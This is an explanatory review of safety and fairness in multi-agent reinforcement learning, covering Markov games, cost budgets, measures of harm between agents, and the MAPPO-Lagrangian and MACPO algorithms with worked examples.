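# Safety and Fair Reward Distribution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

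## How several agents learn together, and what total reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, drones in a swarm or traffic lights across a city.

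Designers usually aim for the highest total reward. But a group can reach a high total while one agent damages another, and the same total can be split evenly or go almost entirely to one agent. Researchers in safe MARL try to prevent the damage, while those in fair MARL study how the reward is divided. Both groups use the same mathematical model and mostly the same learning algorithms.

### Markov games

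The model is the Markov game. Take two cars approaching a junction without traffic lights, an example from Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, who use it to show that agents can each act safely by their own lights and still cause an accident together. In the definition that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give, a Markov game has these parts:

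- A set of N agents. Here N = 2.
- A set of states. A state s records what matters for the future, such as the position and speed of both cars.
- A set of actions for each agent. Say that each car can go or wait. The choices of all agents at one moment form the joint action **a**.
- A transition function P(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- A reward function Rᵢ(s, **a**) for each agent i. Car 1's reward depends on what car 2 does too.
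- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, not on earlier states or actions.

An agent's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the policies of all agents together make up the joint policy. An agent's return is the reward it accumulates over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The expected return, Jᵢ, is the average over episodes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts as about 5.9. Discounting also shrinks penalties for harm, so a collision worth −50 counts as only about −6 if it is twenty steps away.

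In many applications an agent sees only part of the state, just as a driver can't see around a corner. The model then includes an observation for each agent, and the agent's policy depends on that observation instead of the full state.

### Team, competitive and mixed-motive games

In a team game, all agents learn from one shared reward. Du and colleagues also describe a looser version in which each agent has its own reward and the common goal is to maximise the average. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Most research on competitive games focuses on games with two players.

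Mixed-motive games include everything between fully cooperative and fully competitive games. Each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two cars that meet at a junction are in such a game. If one car lets the other cross first, the first to cross gets 10 and the other gets 6. If both wait, each gets 4. If both go, they collide and each gets −50. Both cars lose from a crash, but each gets more by crossing first than by letting the other pass. Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which every agent does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off.

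The designer partly decides what kind of game the agents play. A company that owns both cars can train them on the sum of their rewards, which makes the junction a team game. Two companies that own one car each would probably not train them this way.

In game theory, the standard notion of a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Such an outcome is not necessarily safe or good for the group. The junction has two obvious equilibria, "car 1 goes, car 2 waits" and the reverse. In a third, each car goes at random with a probability of about 9.7%. Each car's expected return is then about 4.2 whether it goes or waits, so neither gains by switching. But both cars go at once and crash in about one in 107 meetings.

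### How the agents learn

Most of the methods in this field are **policy gradient** methods. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and training moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return. The standard formula for that direction is

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In words: try actions, see how well each turned out, and make the ones with high Q more likely.

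Q alone is a noisy guide, because in a good state every action has a high Q. So algorithms usually subtract V(s), the expected return from that state averaged over the policy's choices. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the **advantage** of the action, which is positive only when the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) is the policy, and another (the critic) learns to estimate the values.

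The advantage of a joint action can be split among the agents, taken in any order. It equals the first agent's advantage, averaged over what the others might do, plus the second agent's advantage given the first one's choice, and so on. Suppose the two cars are trained as a team on the sum of their rewards, and each starts by choosing at random with equal odds. The average total is −15. If car 1 goes, the average drops to −42, so its advantage is −27. If car 2 then waits, the total is 16, so car 2's advantage given car 1's choice is +58. The two advantages add up to 31, the difference between 16 and −15. Car 1's going therefore lowers the expected total when car 2 chooses at random, but raises the total above the original average when car 2 waits. This identity needs no special assumption about the reward, and Gu and colleagues build on it by letting agents update their policies one after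 another.

**PPO**, or proximal policy optimisation, discourages large policy updates. The data come from the old policy, so they provide little information about a new policy that behaves very differently, and one oversized update can ruin a policy that worked. PPO takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and caps the benefit of moving that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a car went with probability 0.10 and going turned out well, raising that probability to 0.12 improves the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing. This removes the incentive for a large update without strictly forbidding one. Trust-region methods, which are related to PPO but need more computation, explicitly limit the distance between the old and new policies.

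These algorithms were first developed for single agents, and training several agents together introduces a problem called **non-stationarity**. For car 1, car 2 is part of the environment, and car 2 is learning. Choosing "go" may lead to a crash early in training and a clear road later, once car 2 has learned to brake, even though the road hasn't changed. Past experience becomes outdated, and algorithms whose convergence proofs assume a fixed environment are no longer guaranteed to converge. Du and colleagues report that agents perform worse when they learn independently without accounting for this, though they also cite an argument that a growing population can push agents into useful exploration they wouldn't otherwise attempt. Non-stationarity also affects safety, because a policy that was harmless may stop being so when its partners' behavior changes.

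Treating the whole group as a single agent that picks joint actions removes the moving target, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. The usual compromise is **centralised training with decentralised execution**. During training, a critic sees the global state and every agent's action. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observation alone. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that centralised approaches need a central party with access to every agent's state, which not every application can supply. Under decentralised execution, no component with a full view checks the joint action before it happens unless a designer adds one.

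### What the total leaves out

The usual objective for a group is to maximise J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N, or the average, which ranks joint policies in the same order. We can see the effect by giving car 1 a bonus for speed and comparing three joint policies, using invented numbers.

| Joint policy | Car 1's return | Car 2's return | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cars take turns going first | 8 | 8 | 16 |
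| Car 1 always goes first | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Car 1 never slows down and sometimes hits car 2 | 19 | −2 | 17 |

The third policy has the highest total reward. The total includes the damage to car 2, but car 1's gain can outweigh it. A designer can raise the penalty for a collision, and if that lowered car 2's reward to −20, the total would fall to −1. But a large enough gain for car 1 would still give the policy the highest total again. Safety researchers therefore often record harm separately from reward and set a limit on it, which turns the model into a constrained Markov game.

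The first two rows have the same total reward, so the objective doesn't favour taking turns, and chance events in training can affect which of the two policies the agents end up with. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) distinguishes fairness, which concerns how returns are distributed, from the size of the total. To take the distribution into account, researchers replace the sum with a welfare function, a formula that scores the whole set of returns.

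Solving the safety problem does not guarantee fairness, or the reverse. If car 1 always goes first, there are no collisions, but the outcome is unequal. In the random equilibrium at the junction, both cars have the same expected return, but collisions occur.

Lopsided outcomes also occur outside toy examples. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe work on human-robot teams in which an unconstrained learner identifies the fastest worker and gives that person as many tasks as possible. The learner's reward does not account for burnout or the resentment of everyone else. At traffic lights, minimising total waiting time can leave drivers on one road waiting far longer than those on the others. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes "leader-follower" patterns as a frequent result of maximising total reward.

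Using total reward is reasonable in some settings because it is simple and lets a team use methods built for a single agent. If one company owns all the robots in a warehouse, it hardly matters which robot collects the points, and the company can weigh repair bills against faster deliveries. The case for total reward is weaker when the agents act for different people, or when they cause a harm that nobody would accept in exchange for other gains. Letting every agent pursue its own reward does not solve the problem either. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that this may not produce an efficient result for the group.

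### Two young research areas

Research on safety grew out of constrained optimisation. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes set out the single-agent problem of maximising reward while keeping costs under given limits. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the multi-agent version to Altman and Adam Shwartz in 2000. Practical learning methods came much later. In 2021 Gu and colleagues still called safe multi-agent learning "an emerging research domain". They found few methods that could learn without a model of the environment, and most existing methods came from robotics and relied on assumptions specific to that field. They also built a benchmark, because the field had no common one.

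Reuel and Ma date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning to a 2017 paper by Shahin Jabbari and colleagues, which required that an algorithm never favour an action over another with an equal or better long-run value. That rule concerns how one agent chooses among its actions. Work on fairness between agents is older. Reuel and Ma's own survey includes a 2010 study of air traffic over Brasília and a 2014 paper by Chongjie Zhang and Julie Shah on raising the return of the worst-off agent. Methods based on neural networks followed in 2019 and 2021. Reuel and Ma still called the understanding of fairness in reinforcement learning "nascent", and complained that researchers used inconsistent definitions, often without justifying their choice.

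Even without a count of papers per year, the work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety researchers now take the problem statement as given. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) defines a constrained Markov game in nearly the same notation as Gu and colleagues, then addresses scale. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* drops the assumption that agents act at fixed intervals. In *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people state the safety rules in ordinary language. They report far fewer violations at similar task performance, though without formal guarantees.

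Kushwaha and colleagues, in a version of their survey dated April 2026, still call safe MARL "a young research area", but the two works they cite for this are from 2021 and 2023, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of the field's current state. They give better evidence when they observe that most existing work deals with cooperative agents and that methods for finding equilibria that respect safety limits are not well developed. Deng, Li and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, add that existing approaches give "only soft guarantees". Calling the field "emerging" probably understates how developed the work on team games is by now, but it still seems about right for mixed-motive games.

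Fairness research has grown, but researchers have not agreed on what to measure. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, define fairness by sensitive attributes such as race and gender. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) defines it as an even workload, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* looks at each agent's own reward. *FairTest* (2026), a tool for finding unfairness in multi-agent systems, also suggests growth, since people tend to build such tools only once there are systems worth testing. Reuel and Ma's term "nascent" therefore still fits the field's understanding of fairness, though no longer its level of activity. *Where are the Humans?* (2026), a review of fairness in the neighbouring field of multi-agent systems built on generative AI, uses the same word.

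Researchers have begun to apply techniques from safety to fairness. AdaFair-MARL keeps workloads even with adaptive Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalty weights that safety researchers use to limit harm.

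## What counts as harming another agent

A designer needs a numerical measure of harm in order to limit it. Researchers mostly take one of three approaches. They list bad events and cap how often these happen, measure how much one agent reduces what the others can achieve, or compare the actual outcome with the one a different action would have produced. These approaches can give conflicting results for the same behaviour.

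Two warehouse robots, A and B, share a corridor. If A takes a shortcut through the corridor, A earns a reward of 10 and B, which has to go around, earns 5. If A waits for B to pass, A earns 7 and B earns 8. The robots never collide, and their total reward is 15 either way. If A weren't in the warehouse, B would earn 8. Whether the shortcut harms B depends on how harm is defined.

### Costs and budgets

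In a constrained Markov game, each agent i has one or more cost functions Cⱼⁱ, one for each kind of harm j, and a budget cⱼⁱ for each of them. Gu and colleagues call a joint policy π feasible if it satisfies

Jⱼⁱ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⱼⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ cⱼⁱ  for every agent i and every cost j

Agent i's average discounted cost over an episode must stay within its budget. The agents look for the joint policy with the highest return among those that keep every agent within its budget. Gu and colleagues study a team game, but the inequality would be the same if each agent had its own reward.

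The cost in this formula depends on the state and on agent i's own action aₜⁱ, not on what the other agents do at that moment. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action has only local effects at first, and other agents suffer the consequences later. A car that runs a red light may endanger nobody immediately, but the disrupted traffic can soon cause an accident. The other agents' costs then rise because the state has changed.

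This works less neatly for the two cars at the junction, where going is dangerous only if the other car goes too. A cost that depends only on car 1's action is the same whether or not car 2 goes. To record the crash, the designer has to include the damage in the next state and penalize it there, one step late. The alternative is a joint cost, C(s, **a**), which is 1 when both cars go and 0 otherwise. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) uses joint penalties for robots that do little or no damage alone but cause damage together. Joint penalties make the robots depend on each other even when their tasks are independent, and the designer then needs a way to divide the blame among them.

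Either way, the designer defines the cost, and the agents ignore any harm the designer left out. A cost of 1 per collision would record no harm in the corridor. The designer could add a cost for delaying another robot, but would then have to decide how much delay B should tolerate, which is most of the original question.

A budget for agent B limits the costs that the designer has assigned to B, but not necessarily what other agents do to B. Those costs may represent danger to B or to things around it, since Gu and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it is dangerous for either. One of their examples is a warehouse robot that damages its own parts.

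### Harm on average and harm in a single state

A budget of this kind limits an average. In the random equilibrium at the junction, the cars crash in about one in 107 meetings. If a crash counts as 1, a budget of 0.01 per meeting allows this behaviour. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, the same budget allows a crash after twenty steps in about 8% of episodes.

An average can also hide where the harm occurs. Suppose the cars meet in fog once in 200 episodes, always crash when they do, and never crash otherwise. The expected cost is 0.005, half the budget, even though the cars are certain to crash whenever they meet in fog.

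Agents that maximise reward have a reason to use up the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues, drawing on Altman's work, note that the best policy under several constraints may have to be random, because a mixture of actions can meet the limits exactly. If a reckless policy earns more than a careful one but has a cost of 1 per episode, and the careful one has a cost of 0, a budget of 0.1 allows the agents to use the reckless policy in a tenth of episodes.

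The stricter option is to require C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm's torque limit, where a single violation can ruin the hardware, and a minimum distance between vehicles. In theory, a designer can express such a rule by sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, after any violation. In practice, these rules are hard to learn, and designers often add a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions. Limiting only the average seems fine for motor wear or energy use, where less on one day can offset more on another, but it is much harder to defend for collisions with people.

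### Loss to others

Another approach defines harm by how an agent's behaviour affects everyone else. It comes from research on side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent makes while pursuing an incomplete objective. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stood on the shortest path. Many earlier methods penalised an agent for how far it had moved the world from some baseline, but several measured that change by the agent's own future options. They can therefore miss harm to others, such as when a robot takes the only key to a workshop and locks everyone else out while keeping all its own options.

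Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent estimate how another agent would fare by imagining itself in the other's position. This assumes that the two agents want at least some of the same things. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, dropped that assumption and used the returns that other agents could expect. In one of their formulas, an agent that finishes its task in state s′ receives

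α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, V(s) is the return that another agent can expect from state s, and s₀ is the initial state. The acting agent may not know who the others are or what they want, so it averages over several possible V, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives itself relative to others. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off.

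Without the minimum, the agent also has a reason to help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with in turn. An agent that maximises the others' average return moves the doll closer to most of them. An agent that maximises the worst case puts it where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the minimum, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

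The main experiments use a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, where two agents each have to build a box and share a single key. In the version where both act at once, the formula has no baseline. The acting agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's reward, while the other agent follows fixed rules.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Acting agent's return | Other agent's return | Total |
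| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the returns. Putting the key back lowers the acting agent's return by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the acting agent's return by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. Even a tiny concern for the other agent was enough to prevent the loss of 90.

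But caring about one agent can hurt another. In a second example, agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through its garden. With a weight of 1 on agent 2, the acting agent takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path as well.

These are small demonstrations, and they rely on assumptions that rarely hold in MARL. The other agents don't learn, and in the basic version they act only after the first agent has finished. If they did learn, V would change during training. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no method for estimating V realistically, that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent may sometimes avoid finishing its task to escape the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tests a penalty based on the agent's own abilities,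 warns developers not to rely blindly even on a well-tested penalty.

We apply the formula to the corridor, ignoring discounting and setting α₁ to 1. If the baseline is the 8 that B would earn without A, the shortcut is worth 10 + 5α₂ to A and waiting is worth 7 + 8α₂. A therefore waits only if α₂ is above 1. If the baseline is 5, because B is used to A taking the shortcut, the shortcut is still worth 10 + 5α₂ but waiting is worth only 7 + 5α₂, so A takes the shortcut however large α₂ is.

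### Counterfactual harm

Comparing expected returns can miss harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom still die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore raise survival from 50% to 80%. But treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it.

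To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action ā. For action a in context x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }

where U is the affected person's utility and y* runs over the outcomes that the default could have produced, given what actually happened. The maximum stops a benefit to one patient from cancelling a harm to another. With "no treatment" as the default and survival worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

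An agent can then maximise U − λh, where λ sets how averse it is to causing harm. Using a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the treatment's effect. The model covers a single decision by a single agent. For reinforcement learning, they propose subtracting λh from the reward at every step, but they don't test this.

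They also prove a result relevant to budgets. It covers any objective that scores only what actually happens, and they include cost functions in this category. Under mild conditions, for each such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent maximising it will cause needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. The proof doesn't establish how common these changes are, so a designer can't use it to judge how much to worry about a particular cost function.

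The counterfactual approach requires a causal model of the environment, which designers often don't have. Simulators help because they let designers replay an episode with the same random events and a different action. Since researchers usually train multi-agent systems in simulation, this requirement may be less of an obstacle than it is in medicine. But someone still has to decide whether the other agents may react to the changed action in the replay.

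Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* d instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

The causation test used by Beckers and colleagues can hold some facts fixed at their actual values, which matters when there are several agents. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does, so comparing his outcome with and without her theft shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't steal anything, in which case Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone. Richens and colleagues also conclude that Alice harmed Bob, by ignoring the effect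 of her theft on Eve.

The two groups disagree about whether this freedom goes too far. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and a second would have shot him if there had been one, so the officer couldn't have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This looks like a problem for MARL, where agents constantly react to each other and there are many facts one could hold fixed. Richens and colleagues avoid this result in the officer's case, but they have to choose which effects to ignore, and Beckers and colleagues reply that this choice also gives the modeller too much freedom.

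Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, though they expect the causal models to be small in practice. That may be true of a court case about one accident, but it seems less likely for dozens of robots that act thousands of times.

### Choosing the baseline

The corridor gives different answers depending on the measure and the baseline:

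| Measure | Baseline | Harm to B from the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision cost | None | 0 |
| Loss to B | A is absent, B earns 8 | 3 |
| Counterfactual harm | A waits by default, B earns 8 | 3 |
| Loss to B or counterfactual harm | A takes the shortcut by custom, B earns 5 | 0 |

Beckers and colleagues' definition determines whether an agent is harmed, but not by how much. The shortcut harms B if the default utility is 8, but not if it is 5.

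Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues consider the choice part of the question. A passing stranger who doesn't treat a patient does no harm, because the natural default is no treatment, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does harm by doing nothing, because the natural default is then treatment. Beckers and colleagues use the example of tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could reasonably expect in the United States, but not in a country where nobody tips. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about.

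Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default never counts as causing harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues would answer that someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. That is reasonable for a person looking back at one case, but a training algorithm needs a default for every state in advance.

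The obvious baselines all have drawbacks. The initial state is easy to measure, but if B's battery runs down while A is working, B's prospects fall below the baseline even though A did nothing to B. Comparing with A's absence avoids this, but it counts A as harming B whenever A gets in B's way in a corridor, which is a demanding standard for a robot that also has work to do. Comparing with customary behavior can make a bad custom count as harmless by definition. If designers took A's current policy as the custom and updated it during training, A could make B slightly worse off in each round while the measured harm stayed small.

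Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The manufacturer considers only two options, swerving or doing nothing, and can argue that swerving was justified. The driver says the car should have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both crashes. Adding this third option makes the car's action harmful in a stricter sense, since a better outcome was available.

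The choice of baseline matters most in **competition**. If two robots want the last free charging station and A gets there first, B is worse off than it would have been without A. If the baseline is A's absence, winning a race is therefore always harmful, and an agent in a zero-sum game could avoid harm only by not winning. A default utility handles this better. Beckers and colleagues say that Batman doesn't harm Robin by failing to give him golf clubs, because Robin had no claim to them. Likewise, if nobody has a claim to the charging station, B's default is what it earns in a fair race, win or lose. But A harms B by jamming its navigation, because B then gets less than it could expect from a fair race. This matches most people's intuitions about competition, but the definition doesn't say what a fair race is, so the rules have to be specified separately.

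**People outside the game** have no reward function, so neither total reward nor a fairness measure based on the agents' returns includes them. A cost function can cover them if the designer thinks to include them, for example through a penalty for endangering pedestrians. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula could in principle cover anything with a value function. They mention waterways and the climate, though someone would have to define what is good for each.

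Another question is whether failing to help a bystander counts as harm. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot might push people into the river, and it might also pass people who have already fallen in and will drown without help. If harm is measured against what would have happened without the robot, ignoring a drowning person is harmless, because that person would have drowned anyway. Dargasz instead gives the robot a duty not to push people, which constrains how it makes deliveries, and a duty to rescue people who are drowning, which is a separate task that interrupts the delivery. The robot learns these duties from a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, who corrects it when it overlooks one. The judge also helps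 it learn which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both, for instance when the only way to reach a drowning person in time is to knock someone else off the bridge.

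## Training agents to stay within a cost budget

Most learning algorithms improve a policy by raising a single score, so a designer who sets a budget for harm needs a way to include it in training. Gu and colleagues developed two algorithms that do this. MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty until the agents stay within the budget. MACPO allows only policy updates that should keep every cost within its budget.

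### An adjustable price on cost

A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty for unsafe events, but agents may not learn the task if the penalty is too large. In the navigation experiments in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, the penalty for a collision was half the reward for reaching a goal. Larger penalties made the agents no safer and stopped the rewards from converging.

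The Lagrangian method changes the penalty during training. For one cost with expected value J_C and budget c, the score is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − c )

where J is the expected return and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost above the budget. Training alternates between two steps:

1. **Policy update.** Hold λ fixed and change the policy to raise L. Since λc is then a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λC.
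2. **Multiplier update.** Measure the cost of the new policy and set λ to max( 0, λ + η (measured cost − c) ), where η is a step size.

Suppose the budget is 25, the multiplier is 0.10 and the step size is 0.01. The agents run some episodes and their average cost is 40, which is 15 over the budget. The multiplier rises to 0.10 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25. Behaviour that adds 10 to the cost must now bring at least 2.5 in reward to be worthwhile, up from 1. The agents become more careful and their average cost falls to 20. The multiplier then drops to 0.25 + 0.01 × (20 − 25) = 0.20. If the cost settles at 25, the multiplier stops changing.

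The multiplier goes up only after the agents have exceeded the budget, so this method can't prevent violations early in training. The step size also matters. With a step size of 0.1, the same two measurements would move the multiplier from 0.10 to 1.60 and then to 1.10. The agents might overreact to such large changes, and the cost could swing above and below the budget for a long time.

Gu and colleagues give the standard argument for why this should lead to the best policy within the budget. They compare policies by their lowest score over all multipliers. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising the multiplier lowers its score without limit. If a policy is within the budget, its score is lowest when the multiplier is zero, and that score is simply the return. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the budget. This argument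 fixes the policy before choosing the multiplier, while the algorithm looks for the best policy for a given multiplier. With several agents, the two orders can give different answers.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian combines the adjustable price with PPO. The team has one critic for the shared reward, and each agent has a further critic for each of its costs. To decide whether an action should become more likely, the algorithm subtracts the priced cost advantages from the reward advantage:

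A(s, **a**) − Σⱼ λⱼ Aⱼ(s, aⁱ)

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 10. With a multiplier of 0.25, the combined advantage is 0.5, so the action becomes more likely. Raising the multiplier to 0.40 lowers the combined advantage to −1, so the action becomes less likely. The algorithm then applies PPO's usual clipping.

The agents update their policies one at a time, in a new random order at each iteration. Each agent should respond to the new policies of the agents that updated before it, but the data were collected under the old ones. The algorithm corrects for this by reweighting the data. For example, if car 1's probability of going has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6, then when car 2 updates, the samples in which car 1 went count 1.2 times as much and those in which it waited count 0.8 times as much.

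The published pseudocode resets the multipliers to zero at the start of each agent's update and then adjusts them over a few rounds, whereas the worked example carries their values over from one iteration to the next. The list of settings includes a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, so the code may start from that value rather than zero. Gu and colleagues used five rounds and acknowledge that this can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

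### MACPO and its guarantee

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) also updates the agents one at a time in a random order. It relies on splitting the joint advantage into one term per agent, where each term takes the earlier agents' choices as given. If each agent in turn finds a change that makes its term positive, the sum is positive and the team's return should rise.

But the algorithm estimates these advantages in states that the old joint policy visited, and the new one may visit others. Each agent must therefore stay within a trust region, which limits the KL divergence between its old and new policies. KL divergence is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

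For costs, Gu and colleagues state a bound on how much an update can raise agent i's cost j:

new cost ≤ old cost + Lⱼⁱ + νⱼⁱ Σₕ D(old πʰ, new πʰ)

Lⱼⁱ is the estimated change in cost from agent i's own new policy. The last term allows for error and grows as all the agents' policies move further from their old ones. D is the largest KL divergence across states, and νⱼⁱ equals 4γ max|Aⱼⁱ| / (1 − γ)², where max|Aⱼⁱ| is the largest absolute value of the agent's cost advantage.

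Each agent looks for the best new policy that keeps the right-hand side within its own budget. It must also limit its policy change so that it can't use up what remains of any other agent's budget. The agents update in sequence, so later ones get whatever room the earlier ones have left.

According to the theorem, the team's expected return never falls between iterations, and every cost stays within its budget at every iteration. Given the bound, this follows because an agent can always keep its old policy, which meets the budgets by assumption, so its best permitted choice can't be worse than no change.

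The bound permits only tiny updates. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 1 below its budget, the distances moved by all agents may add up to about 0.000025. In the MuJoCo experiments, the practical algorithm allows each agent an average distance of 0.0065, about 260 times that total.

To make learning feasible, MACPO departs from the theorem in several ways:

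- It limits the average KL divergence over sampled states instead of the largest, so a policy may change a great deal in a state that the agents rarely visit.
- It drops the allowance for error from the cost constraint, and replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations.
- It estimates the advantages from samples with neural networks, whereas the theorem assumes exact values for every state and action.
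- It can start from a policy that is over budget, as it does in the experiments. The proof needs a first policy that is within every budget.

A line search catches some of the resulting errors by shrinking the proposed step until the sampled reward improves and the sampled costs satisfy the constraints. If the approximate solution is still over budget, MACPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves the agent's policy as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers its cost most. One such step is not guaranteed to bring the cost within budget, and Gu and colleagues define it only for agents with a single cost.

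The bound itself also appears to have a gap. Suppose that whenever car 2 runs a red light, car 1 incurs a cost of 1 at the next step, whatever car 1 does. Car 1's actions don't affect its own cost, so all its cost advantages are zero. Both added terms in the bound are then zero, which implies that car 1's cost can't rise, but it does rise if car 2 runs the light more often. The proof uses a result that requires the cost advantage of the joint action, but substitutes the advantage of agent i's own action, averaged over the other agents' old policies. This leaves out the delayed effect on other agents that Gu and colleagues describe in their own red-light example. Using the joint action would close the gap, but each agent's cost estimate would then depend on every agent's new policy, and agents could no longer plan their updates from their own costs alone.

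### Experiments with robots

Whether MACPO keeps agents within budget therefore has to be determined mostly by experiment. Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on two benchmarks they built. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds hazards to walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same for robot arms. Each agent controls part of the robot. In the HalfCheetah task, for example, two agents may control three joints each, or six agents one joint each.

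| Task | When the cost is 1 | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ManyAgent Ant, in a corridor 9 m wide | The robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 1 |
| Ant, in a 10 m corridor with angled walls | The same | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, in a corridor with moving bombs | The robot is within 9 m of a bomb | 5 |
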